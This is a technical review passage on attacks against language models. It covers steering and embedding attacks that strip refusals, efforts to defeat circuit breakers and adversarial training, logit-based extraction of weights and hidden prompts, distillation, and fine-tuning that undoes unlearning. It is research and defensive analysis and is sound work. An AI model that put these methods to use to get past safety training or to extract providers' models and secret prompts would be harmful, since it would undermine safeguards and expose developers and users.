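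An attacker can make the effect much more general by averaging vectors. Korznikov and colleagues averaged 20 random vectors that had each broken the same request, then tried the result on the other 99 requests. Across models, it succeeded about four times as often as an ordinary random vector. Success rose from 5.7 to 63.4 percent on Falcon3 7B, but the method worked badly on Qwen2.5 32B. Plausibly, each successful vector contains a small useful part and a lot of noise, and averaging 20 of them keeps the useful part while shrinking the noise by a factor of $\sqrt{20}$, or about 4.5.

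Researchers disagree about what the useful part is. Korznikov and colleagues found almost no overlap between the harmful features and the standard refusal direction, and concluded that the effect doesn't come from simply cancelling it. Li and colleagues found that overlap predicted the effect very well. In five of their six models, the correlation between a vector's similarity to the refusal direction and its effect on attack success was between −0.92 and −0.95. (The figures they report imply only about nine vectors per model.)

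The two results can be reconciled. Li and colleagues used vectors for personality traits, which can overlap substantially with the refusal direction, whereas a random vector in a space of thousands of dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any given direction. When they removed the overlapping part, the effect on attack success shrank by only 15 to 25 percent in the models above 3 billion parameters. So overlap with the refusal direction seems to be a good warning sign, but some other part of the vector causes most of the damage.

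### Broad effects from a narrow vector

Fine-tuning a model on insecure code can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested whether adding a vector to a model's activations could produce this effect without fine-tuning that model. They fine-tuned a copy of Qwen3.5-27B on insecure code, averaged the difference between the two models' activations over 6,000 programming requests, and added the average to the original model's activations.

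The original model answered none of the harmful requests in two standard sets. With the vector, it gave harmful and coherent answers to 23.3 percent of one set and 35.3 percent of the other, as graded by GPT-4o-mini. The fine-tuned model did so for 19.8 and 28.7 percent, and its answers more often contained stray code. Vectors from fine-tuning on bad medical advice or risky financial advice also raised the rate of harmful answers, while those from fine-tuning on secure code had no comparable effect.

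Cao and colleagues conclude that steering can be more dangerous than the fine-tuning it comes from. This is probably partly because they added three times the average difference. In a separate test, adding it once produced harmful answers to 0.3 percent of requests, and adding two and a half times as much produced them for 37 percent. At five times, only 4 of 313 answers were coherent. The same test gave 13 percent at three times, the strength used in the main experiment, so the results depend heavily on details of the set-up.

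The label "misalignment" is also debatable here. The original finding concerned hostile answers to open-ended questions, and a model that gave such answers could still refuse directly harmful requests. Both of Cao and colleagues' test sets consist of harmful requests, so they mostly measured a loss of refusals. Their vectors do generalise across subjects much better than the features that Korznikov and colleagues tested. The attacker needs a fine-tuned model to compute such a vector, but anyone can apply it afterwards. The vector is only a few thousand numbers per layer.

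### Why a vector gives more control than a token

Before the first layer, the model uses a table to replace each input token with a vector, called the token's embedding. In an embedding attack, someone who runs the inference loop skips the table and feeds in any vector they choose, including ones that correspond to no token and so can't be produced by typing text.

It has a practical advantage over a search for words. An attacker who wants a certain output $y$ can look for a change $\delta$ to the embeddings $e$ that minimises

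$$-\sum_j \log p_\theta(y_j \mid e + \delta,\, y_{<j})$$

The gradient shows directly how to improve $\delta$, whereas a prompt search has to try many token swaps and keep the ones that help.

The other advantage is capacity. One token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries about 15.6 bits. An embedding of 512 numbers, stored in 16 bits each, carries 8,192 bits, about 525 times as much. Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, proposed that an attacker's control over the output grows in proportion to this capacity. If the attacker controls the embeddings of $a$ tokens, the longest exact output they can force is

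$$t_{\max} = \kappa\, \frac{f a}{n}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{d\,p}{\chi \log_2 V}$$

where $f$ is the fraction of each vector they may change, $n$ the number of different prompts on which the same change must work, $d$ the length of the vector, $p$ the bits per number and $V$ the size of the vocabulary. The constant $\chi$ is the number of input bits needed to fix one output bit.

Fort's experiments on models with 33 million to 2.8 billion parameters supported the law, with $\chi$ between about 16 and 25. In a 70-million-parameter model, an attacker who controlled the embedding of a single token could dictate about 24 tokens of output. By the formula, control over two embeddings would fix about 48 tokens after one prompt, or 12 tokens after each of four prompts. An attacker who could only substitute tokens needed to change about eight to fix one token of output. Controlling an embedding was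 therefore about 190 times as powerful as substituting a token. That is less than 525, perhaps because the model doesn't use all 16 bits.

Putting other tokens between the altered embedding and the output did little to protect the model. The attack lost no strength with up to 100 tokens in between, and with around 1,000, one embedding still determined about eight output tokens. These experiments did not test current large models, so extending the law to them is a guess.

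Forcing an exact text isn't dangerous in itself, because the attacker has to know the text already. The vector is large enough to contain the text, so when researchers use activation attacks to test whether a model has unlearned something, the text they recover may come from the vector rather than the model. To get past a refusal, an attacker only has to force a compliant opening. A prefill usually does that with much less effort, so embedding attacks matter most against models that resist prefills.

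Some outsiders can influence the embeddings without controlling the inference loop. Many models that accept images convert each image into vectors and insert these among the token embeddings. Some systems insert retrieved documents the same way. Fort points out that whoever controls those images or documents gets some of the same power.

### Correcting the vector

A developer who wants to steer a model safely can try to remove the harmful part of the vector first. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, a paper from August, do this with a direction that they learn instead of the standard refusal direction. They replace $v$ with

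$$v^* = v - (\hat r^\top v)\,\hat r$$

and use gradients to choose $\hat r$ so that the steered model stays at least as likely as the unsteered one to produce refusal words in answer to harmful requests. Two constraints limit the search. The vector must keep its intended effect, and refusals of harmless requests must not rise.

The table gives attack success rates on harmful requests, averaged over three steered traits and seven conditions, six of which used a prompt attack.

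| Steering | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original vector | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

The corrected vectors kept between 88 and 113 percent of their intended effect on average. On both Qwen models, success fell below the unsteered level, so the corrected vector must be making these models refuse more. Refusals of harmless but suspicious-sounding requests rose by at most about four points, but in a test on Llama without either constraint, refusals of harmless requests rose by 50 points.

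The correction also held up against three automated prompt-search attacks that were not used in training. This is good evidence about attackers who can only enter text, but it doesn't apply to attackers who can choose the vector, since they would use the uncorrected one.

Developers can also steer towards refusal as a defence. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* reports that strengthening refusal features made a model more robust to jailbreaks, including ones spread over several turns. But the model did worse on several general benchmarks, even on safe inputs.

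### Training a model to withstand changed activations

For open weights, the defence has to be in the weights. Latent adversarial training shows the model harmful requests while an opponent alters its activations, and trains it to refuse anyway. If $y_{\text{safe}}$ is a refusal, the training solves

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon}\ -\log p_\theta\big(y_{\text{safe}} \mid x,\ h + \delta\big)\Big]$$

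The limit $\epsilon$ on the size of the change is a weakness because someone who runs the loop can exceed it. There is still a practical limit, since very large changes make the output incoherent.

An attacker can also adapt to the effects of this training. In 2025, Alexandra Abbas and colleagues found that it had concentrated refusal into fewer directions in a version of Llama 2 7B. Compared with conventionally trained versions, the model was more resistant to refusal vectors computed on other models but more vulnerable to one computed from its own activations. Anyone with the weights can compute that vector.

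Circuit breakers, which Andy Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024, take a different approach. Instead of teaching a refusal, the training disrupts the activations that lead to harmful text. For harmful examples it minimises

$$\max\big(0,\ \cos(h_\theta(x),\, h_0(x))\big)$$

where $h_0$ are the original model's activations and $h_\theta$ the new ones, while a second term keeps activations on harmless text as they were. When the model starts on something harmful, its activations should leave their usual path and the answer should break down, whatever prompt led there.

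In the original tests, most embedding attacks on these models failed. Later the same year, Leo Schwinn and Simon Geisler made a few simple changes to the attack and raised its success rate by more than 80 percentage points, to 100 percent. The original result had depended more on the particular attack than on the defence. Developers who report that a model resists changes to its activations should say how hard the testers tried and whether they adjusted the attack after seeing it fail.

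Some resistance to steering arises without special training. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper et al.) found that models steered off their assigned task sometimes returned to it partway through the answer, while the steering was still active. Llama 3.3 70B did so in 3.8 percent of cases and the smaller models in under 1 percent, which is far too rare to be a safeguard.

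### Activations through someone else's server

Large models need expensive hardware, so some services let outsiders read and change activations remotely. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a US research service based at Northeastern University, runs open-weight models on shared machines. Researchers write an experiment on their own computer and submit it, and the service reads or changes activations only for that request. Users need a registered key, and the service restricts which operations the submitted code can use.

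These restrictions protect the machines and other users more than they prevent harmful answers. That is reasonable for models whose weights are already public, because anyone with those weights could do the same on their own hardware. The service mainly lowers the cost of working with the largest models.

Goodfire, an interpretability company, offered narrower access. Its public API let customers steer Llama 3.1 8B by choosing from a list of sparse autoencoder features. Choosing from a list gives customers far less control than supplying an arbitrary vector. One choice from 65,000 features at a fixed strength carries about 16 bits, roughly as much as one token, whereas an arbitrary vector of 4,096 numbers carries about 65,000 bits.

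Even so, Korznikov and colleagues got harmful answers through this API with the "brand identity" feature and the default settings. In one answer, the model said it wouldn't write a scam email and then wrote one. Their averaging attack needs no access to weights or probabilities, so it would work through any service that accepts arbitrary vectors and returns text. A service can block that attack by accepting only listed features, but it can't make the list safe by deleting the bad ones, because two-thirds of the tested features could each get the model to comply with several harmful requests. A filter on the finished answer works whichever vector the customer picks, so it is probably the better safeguard.

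## What token probabilities reveal about a model

The attacks described so far mostly aim to produce harmful output. But a customer who can read or infer a model's token probabilities can also learn things the developer meant to keep secret, including the model's size, part of its weights and the hidden instructions in its prompt. The probabilities are also useful for training a competing model.

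### Why logits reveal a model's width

A language model's last layer multiplies the final activation $h$, a vector of $d$ numbers, by a matrix $W$ that has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The result, $Wh$, is the vector of logits. The number $d$ is called the model's width. It is usually a few thousand, while the vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens, so the logits can't all vary independently. If an outsider collects the logit vectors from $n$ prompts as the columns of a matrix $L$, then

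$$L = W\,[\,h_1\ h_2\ \cdots\ h_n\,], \qquad \text{rank}(L) \le d$$

The rank is the largest number of columns of which none is a combination of the others. Suppose a model has a width of 2 and a vocabulary of four tokens:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \\ 2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad h_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix},\quad h_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix},\quad h_3 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

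The three prompts give logits of $(1, 2, 3, 0)$, $(3, 1, 4, 5)$ and $(2, -1, 1, 5)$. The third vector is the second minus the first, and every later prompt will also give some combination of the first two. The rank therefore stops rising at 2, so the outsider learns that the width is 2. The outsider can also fill in missing values. If the service had shown only the first two logits for the third prompt, 2 and −1, the outsider could have worked out the other two.

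Services return probabilities instead of logits, which hides any constant added to all the logits. Subtracting the average log-probability from each vector removes that constant, and the matrix of these vectors still has rank at most $d$. Rounding errors obscure the exact rank in real data, so attackers compute the matrix's singular values, which measure how much the data vary in each independent direction, and look for a sudden drop almost to zero.

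*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) tested this on six open-weight models and found the width to within one or two dimensions for five of them. The exception was GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768 but effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

The same calculation recovers the last layer as $WG$, where $G$ is an unknown invertible $d \times d$ matrix. The logits alone can't determine $G$, because $(WG)(G^{-1}h)$ equals $Wh$. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, this layer has 32,000 rows of 4,096 numbers, about 2 percent of the model's parameters.

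### Extraction from commercial services

In early 2024, OpenAI's API returned the log-probabilities of the five likeliest tokens and let customers add a bias to chosen logits. Carlini and colleagues added a large bias $B$ to four tokens at a time, which pushed them into the top five beside the model's usual first choice, $R$. If $y$ is a returned log-probability and $z$ an original logit, then

$$z_i - z_R = y_i - y_R - B$$

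Each query therefore revealed four logits relative to $R$, and repeating it across the vocabulary gave the whole vector. With OpenAI's permission, the team attacked five of its models:

| OpenAI model | Width found | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the last layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Unpublished | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
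| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Unpublished | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the team not to publish the last two. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) describe the same weakness, which they discovered independently. They collected nearly 6,000 probability distributions from gpt-3.5-turbo and found that the singular values dropped between the 4,600th and 4,650th. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, since widths are often powers of two and faulty outputs would inflate the estimate. Models of that width usually have about 7 billion parameters, though a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token could have many more.

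Neither method reaches the second-to-last layer, because the calculations before the last layer aren't linear. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning the last layer. Their attack was still the first to extract precise information about the weights of a deployed commercial language model.

### How providers responded

According to the blog post accompanying *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), the team notified the affected providers in December 2023. Google changed its API about three months later, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both limited how customers could combine logit bias and log-probabilities in the same request. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so its models were not vulnerable to this attack.

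In the OpenAI forum thread *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, one customer noticed that from about 4 March logit bias no longer affected which log-probabilities the API returned. It also now returned 20 of them instead of five.

An API that allows logit bias but returns no log-probabilities still leaks information through the bias search described earlier. The best such method Carlini and colleagues found takes 3.7 queries per logit, about 15 times the 0.25 needed with log-probabilities. Finlayson and colleagues point out that the largest part of the work is done only once. After someone has collected $d$ full vectors, each new one requires only about $d$ values instead of one for every token, and anyone can reuse the vectors once they are published.

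Removing logit bias is a stronger defence, and Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover full outputs without it. But customers use logit bias to control the model's output. Carlini and colleagues suggest replacing it with a list of banned tokens, which would keep some of this control and still block their attack. They also warn that unrestricted temperature and top-k settings might leak logits.

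### Extraction since 2024

Most models scale the final activation to a fixed length before the last layer, so the activations lie on a sphere. The last layer stretches and rotates that sphere into a high-dimensional ellipse. Fitting the ellipse would reveal more about $W$ than the rank does, but it takes about $d^2/2$ outputs. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) estimate in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* that collecting them would cost about $1,000 for babbage-002, $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo and more than $16 million for a model with 70 billion parameters. They extrapolate that fitting the ellipse for a model of that last size would take thousands of years. They propose using the ellipse as a signature that a trusted third party could check to confirm that a model had produced a given set of probabilities.

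Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, recovered the constant that probabilities don't reveal. Computers store numbers with limited precision, and the gap between neighbouring values doubles at each power of two. Logits of 30 and 28 give the same probabilities as logits of 29.875 and 27.875. But if a customer adds biases chosen to bring both tokens' logits close to 32, rounding can make a different token win in each case. If the range of the logits is known, at most 52 such queries reveal two of them exactly. Chen and Gong also extracted the whole last layer of a very small model, up to the unknown $G$, by observing only which tokens won. A provider can suppress the leak of the constant by subtracting the largest logit from all of them before adding the bias.

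The rank argument also extends approximately from single tokens to whole answers. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, built matrices of logits with a row for each prompt and columns for possible continuations. Across many open-weight models, matrices of much lower rank approximated these well. They could therefore express one prompt's row as a combination of the rows for unrelated or even nonsensical prompts, and use the model's logits on those prompts to write a coherent continuation of the first. Since the model never received the original prompt, a filter on incoming requests might not catch this attack. They demonstrated the method on a model with about a billion parameters, and it requires far more logits than an ordinary answer does.

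### Recovering hidden prompts

Many services keep their system prompts confidential. In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) trained a small model to reconstruct hidden prompts from a language model's probabilities for a single next token. It recovered 27 percent of test prompts exactly from Llama 2 7B and 23 percent from the chat version. A similar model, given one sampled answer from the chat version instead of the probabilities, recovered none exactly. When the team replaced one word of a text with a synonym, the probabilities of unlikely tokens still showed the change many words later.

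Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, improved on this by using the rank argument to compress each distribution to about $d$ numbers, which made it practical to use the probabilities from many steps of the answer. Exact recovery from Llama 2 Chat rose to 51 percent on prompts similar to the training data. On requests for code, which the training data did not cover, it reached 60 percent, compared with 17 percent for the best earlier method. Llama 3.1 8B was harder to invert, with 33 percent on similar prompts and 22 percent on code requests. Nazir and colleagues suggest that this is because it had more thorough safety and instruction training.

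Probabilities can also leak details of a picture. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) asked models whether an image contained a certain object and requested a one-word answer. They then trained simple classifiers to infer other facts from the logits. With only the top 20 visible, as in Google's Gemini API and several of OpenAI's, a classifier identified the object's colour 48 percent of the time for one Qwen model, against 12 percent by chance. That figure is less impressive because some questions had named the colour. The object's size was harder to infer, with 67 percent accuracy against 50 percent by chance.

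Hiding token probabilities doesn't fully protect a prompt. In *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs* (2026), a model with a four-digit PIN in its hidden prompt wrote lists of numbers unrelated to the PIN. By adding up how likely about 20 such lists were under each of the 10,000 possible PINs, the researchers identified 24 of 50 PINs exactly. Computing those likelihoods presumably requires a copy of the model or a closely related one, so services built on open-weight models are probably the most exposed.

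### Identifying the sampler

Customers can also work out a service's sampling settings from its answers, as two teams led by Daphne Ippolito and Ali Naseh showed in 2023. Under top-k sampling, a repeated prompt never produces more than $k$ different next tokens. Under top-p sampling, the number varies from prompt to prompt. If the customer knows the model's original probabilities $p$ and measures how often each token appears, $f$, two tokens are enough to find the temperature:

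$$\ln\frac{f_i}{f_j} = \frac{1}{T}\,\ln\frac{p_i}{p_j}$$

Suppose two tokens have original probabilities of 67 and 24 percent but are sampled 87 and 12 percent of the time. The logarithm of their ratio has roughly doubled, so the temperature is about 0.5. Sampling settings like this are a minor secret, and many services let customers choose them.

### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. The student doesn't need the teacher's weights or design. If the teacher gives token $v$ the probability $p(v)$ and the student gives it $q(v)$, training on probabilities minimises

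$$-\sum_v p(v) \log q(v)$$

at every position. Training on text minimises $-\log q(v)$ for the one token that the teacher happened to pick. Averaged over many samples, the two are equal, so text pushes the student towards the same result with more noise. To learn from samples that a token has a 9 percent probability, to within a tenth of that figure, a developer would need about 1,000 samples at that position. A service that returns probabilities gives the answer in one query.

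In theory, the difference between having logits and having only samples can be much larger. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) proves that a reasonable number of logit queries is enough to learn any model whose logits are close enough to low rank. Some models of rank 2 are probably impossible to learn efficiently from samples alone. But these are worst cases, and in the model the paper measured, the low-rank approximation improves with rank much more slowly than the theorem requires.

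A student model also doesn't need accurate probabilities for every token to become useful. It can learn a great deal from the text of correct solutions to many different problems. However, Morris and colleagues cite work from 2023 suggesting that copies might pick up a model's style but not its knowledge.

In September 2026, the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of using distillation to copy American models on an industrial scale. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), alleges that the companies extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models over millions of requests, using intermediaries to avoid detection and shared subscriptions to cut costs. The agencies describe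 distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy, but accept that the technique has legitimate uses.

The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out later that year, months after R1. Oddly, the models that Moonshot allegedly used include GPT-OSS-20B, whose weights anyone can download. These problems are a reason to treat the advisory's claims about specific models with caution, though they don't refute the broader accusation.

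### What hiding probabilities achieves

A provider that offers neither log-probabilities nor logit bias blocks the known ways of extracting a model's last layer. If it hides log-probabilities but still offers logit bias, extraction costs more but still works. Hiding probabilities also makes prompt recovery less accurate but doesn't prevent it, so a provider shouldn't rely on a hidden prompt to protect passwords or customer data.

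Hiding token probabilities is least effective against distillation. The campaigns that the US agencies describe collected answers, code and reasoning, all of which are text. Providers can hide some of the reasoning, but they can't withhold the answers that customers pay for.

The remaining defense is detection. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) monitors traffic as a whole, because each request may look ordinary even when thousands together form a pattern. Spreading the requests over many accounts and resellers weakens that pattern, so the NSA, CISA and FBI urge companies to share information. The agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers to suspected distillers. That could harm an honest customer who sends many varied requests and couldn't easily tell that the answers had become worse.

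Hiding probabilities also makes it harder for customers to check what they are buying. As Finlayson and colleagues explained in 2024, a customer who can recover full logit vectors can monitor the space those vectors occupy. If the logits change but the space stays the same, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or updated only part of the model. If the space changes too, the provider has probably retrained or replaced the model. A customer who sees only text needs many more samples to detect such a change and has more trouble identifying its cause.

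## Claims that a model lacks dangerous knowledge

A developer who says a model won't help anyone build a biological weapon may mean only that the model refuses such requests. Some developers make the stronger claim that the model lacks the knowledge to help. They may have tried to remove that knowledge by unlearning, which is further training meant to delete something a model has learned. Or they may have kept it out by data filtering, which is deleting documents on the subject before training.

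An attacker who controls the inference loop can test any claim that a model lacks dangerous knowledge. A model trained only to refuse still has the knowledge, so the attacker only has to get past the refusal. If unlearning or filtering the training data worked, getting past a refusal gains the attacker nothing, because a new sampler or a general-purpose steering vector contains almost no facts about viruses. Correct answers that the attacker neither supplied nor guessed must therefore come from the weights. Fine-tuning is a less clean test because the new training data can teach the model the missing facts, so evaluators should measure how much data and compute the attacker needs.

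### Traces of deleted facts

One test only reads activations. Anyone with the weights can take $U$, the last-layer matrix that produces the logits, and apply it to the activation $h_\ell$ at an earlier layer $\ell$:

$$p_\ell = \text{softmax}(U h_\ell)$$

This technique, called the logit lens, shows roughly which token the model would predict partway through the forward pass. *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?* (Patil, Hase and Bansal, 2023) applied it to models edited to delete particular facts. The deleted answer was often among the most likely tokens in the middle layers but not at the last layer, so in those cases the edit had hidden the answer without removing it. In the paper's example, the probability of "Spain" rose and later fell. One of the paper's attacks collects the top tokens from the middle layers as candidate answers, and another looks for tokens whose probability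 rises or falls sharply between layers.

A changed sampler gives more ambiguous results. Most tests of unlearning use greedy decoding, which shows only the model's first choice. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, instead measured the expected score of the best of $k$ sampled answers:

$$\text{leak@}k = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{1 \le j \le k} S_j\Big]$$

Here $S_j$ is 1 if answer $j$ implies the correct answer and 0 otherwise. The researchers fine-tuned a small Llama model on facts about invented authors, applied several unlearning methods, and sampled at temperature 1 with no top-p limit.

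| Model | Best of 1 | Best of 128 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on the facts | 29% | 89% |
| Never trained on the facts | 17% | 62% |
| Unlearned with NPO, which makes the known answers less likely | 21% | 75% |
| Unlearned with BLUR-NPO, a later variant | 11% | 55% |
| Unlearned with RULE, the team's own method | 0.1% | 4% |

Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that unlearned models still leak. The model unlearned with NPO rose to 75 percent, but a model that never saw the facts reached 62 percent, so much of the rise must be guessing. Only the gap between the two scores is evidence that NPO left knowledge behind. In another of their tests, which asked for the new number of a bus route formerly numbered 666, a model that had never read the article also produced the right answer, 669, within 64 tries.

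RULE repeatedly samples the model and trains it against outputs that leak the knowledge. Its score of 4 percent is far below what a model without the knowledge would get by guessing, so the training has probably taught the model to avoid the right answers. That may be a good defence against repeated sampling, but it isn't evidence that the model has lost the knowledge.

### Attacks on 65 unlearned models

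Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, ran the broadest comparison of attacks on unlearning. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B, saved eight versions from each, and added one published model, for a total of 65 models. The target was WMDP-Bio, a set of four-option biology questions that experts wrote as a fairly harmless stand-in for knowledge useful in biological weapons. Random guessing would score about 25 percent.

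Five of the attacks changed only the prompt. The other six tampered with the model: two added an optimised change to the embeddings or to the activations at one layer, one deleted the least important weights, and three were forms of fine-tuning. Each change to the prompt or activations had to work across all the questions, so it couldn't contain the answers, as the changes in some embedding attacks can.

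The table gives accuracy for the best version from each method. The last column scores the general quality of the model's conversation.

| Unlearning method | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Quality (out of 10) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| GradDiff: raises the training loss on hazardous text | 25% | 27% | 67% | 1.3 |
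| RMU: scrambles activations on hazardous text | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% | 7.1 |
| RepNoise: pushes activations towards noise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 7.1 |
| ELM: imitates a model without the knowledge | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| Circuit breakers | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| PB&J: removes chosen directions from activations | 31% | 32% | 64% | 7.8 |
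| TAR: trains against simulated fine-tuning | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

Fine-tuning was the most effective attack. Che and colleagues report that it undid the best methods within 16 steps, although their listed settings include runs of 25 and 50 steps. A single step of training on one batch of 64 harmless biology texts raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods. That step can hardly have taught the model the hazardous material, so the knowledge must already have been in the weights.

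TAR resisted best, but the model could barely hold a conversation. The team therefore gives little weight to its robustness.

The study also found that the success rates of the five prompt attacks were closely correlated, at 0.78 to 0.97. Deleting weights, fine-tuning on unrelated text, and attacking embeddings or activations also tended to succeed on the models where prompt attacks did. Fine-tuning on biology followed a different pattern, but the better of two such attacks matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models, and matched or beat a private prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute on 60.

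Fine-tuning on biology therefore gives a fairly safe upper estimate of what prompt attacks will recover, but it is a poor guide to which models they will break. Attacks on activations are better for ranking models by their vulnerability to prompt attacks, but can't show how a model will respond to fine-tuning. All 65 models came from one original model, many of them from the same training run, so these correlations might not hold for other models. The correlations also depended on the test, as success on WMDP-Bio didn't strongly predict results on a different biology test from the institute.

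### Keeping the knowledge out of training

If unlearning mostly hides knowledge, the alternative is to keep that knowledge out of the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data. The filter first searched each document for technical terms from a list that a language model had compiled from about 24,000 biology documents. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 91 percent of the total, went straight into the training data. A small classifier could then check the rest and discard only those that looked hazardous. Filtering used less than 1 percent as much computation as training.

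The strongest filter skipped the classifier and discarded every document with two or more terms, which removed 8.4 percent of the main training set. O'Brien and colleagues found no apparent loss of general ability outside biology.

Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent on WMDP-Bio, so the researchers had to fix the test before they could trust its results. They removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a second version in which the model never sees the options together, and the score depends on the probability it assigns to each one separately. The filtered models scored at about chance on that version.

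The filtered models resisted fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed, more than ten times as much as the unlearning methods withstood. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid circuit breakers but didn't help the attacker against the filtered models. This resistance is much better evidence that a model lacks the knowledge than a refusal or a low score.

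An optimised change to the activations was surprisingly effective on the multiple-choice questions but failed when the options weren't shown. The team suggests that the attack made the model better at guessing from the options, which fits both results.

The main weakness is that a model can use facts it never learned if someone puts them in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions, each answerable from the abstract of a biology paper. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt. Models with circuit breakers often failed to answer correctly even then, so the two safeguards complement each other. However, fine-tuning combined with the abstracts defeated every defence tested. The risk depends on how easily the attacker can find the right documents, and O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can search for the answer could also read it without the model.

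Filtering also works better for facts than for behaviour. Other teams had found that removing toxic text from training data could make models easier to attack, perhaps because they became worse at recognising it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering can block precise technical knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not a general tendency to comply.

### Filtering in 2026

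Later work confirms that filtering works but makes it look less durable. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (January 2026), Rathi and Radford tried to keep medical knowledge out of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters by removing individual medical words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. On medical text, their largest filtered model did no better than an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. When they removed whole documents, the filtered model matched an unfiltered one trained with about 1/30 of the compute.

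Rathi and Radford then measured how much medical text an attacker needed to make each model match the unfiltered one. At the largest model size, undoing token removal took 13 times as much text as undoing RMU unlearning, but undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as much. O'Brien and colleagues found a much larger advantage for document filtering. Medicine is a broad subject that turns up in many ordinary documents, so the filter probably left more of it behind. The measures also differed. Rathi and Radford tracked how well the model predicted medical text, which may recover faster than the ability to answer specific technical questions.

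*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, November 2026) combined filtering medical documents out of the training data with active suppression. After every 50 ordinary training steps, one step made the removed documents less likely under the model. At about a billion parameters, the model that was only filtered reached the unfiltered model's level after training on 0.10 million tokens of medical text, while the suppressed model needed 2.09 million. The increase in tokens needed grew with model size, from 3 times for the smallest model to 20 times for the largest. But attackers could undo every method in the study, and 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01 percent of the text the model was originally trained on.

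The clearest counter-evidence comes from protein models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, October 2026) reports the effects of removing viral proteins from the training data of models with up to 3 billion parameters. Performance on viral proteins fell, more so in larger models, while performance on other proteins hardly changed. Fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored the lost performance, at a computing cost of $47 to $79 for the largest model.

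Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that one of the fine-tuning runs in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50, so 10,000 steps of fine-tuning is a much smaller obstacle than it sounds. However, the estimate assumes that the attacker already has suitable training data, and making the WMDP data and tests cost more than $200,000. A filter therefore protects best when the missing knowledge is hard to find elsewhere, and much less when the removed data are in a public database, as protein sequences often are.

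### Making retraining slow

Tamper-resistant training is meant to make a finished model hard to fine-tune. TAR simulates an attacker who takes a few fine-tuning steps and trains the model to withstand them. In tests by Che and colleagues, only one of nine fine-tuning attacks raised the TAR model's score by more than ten points.

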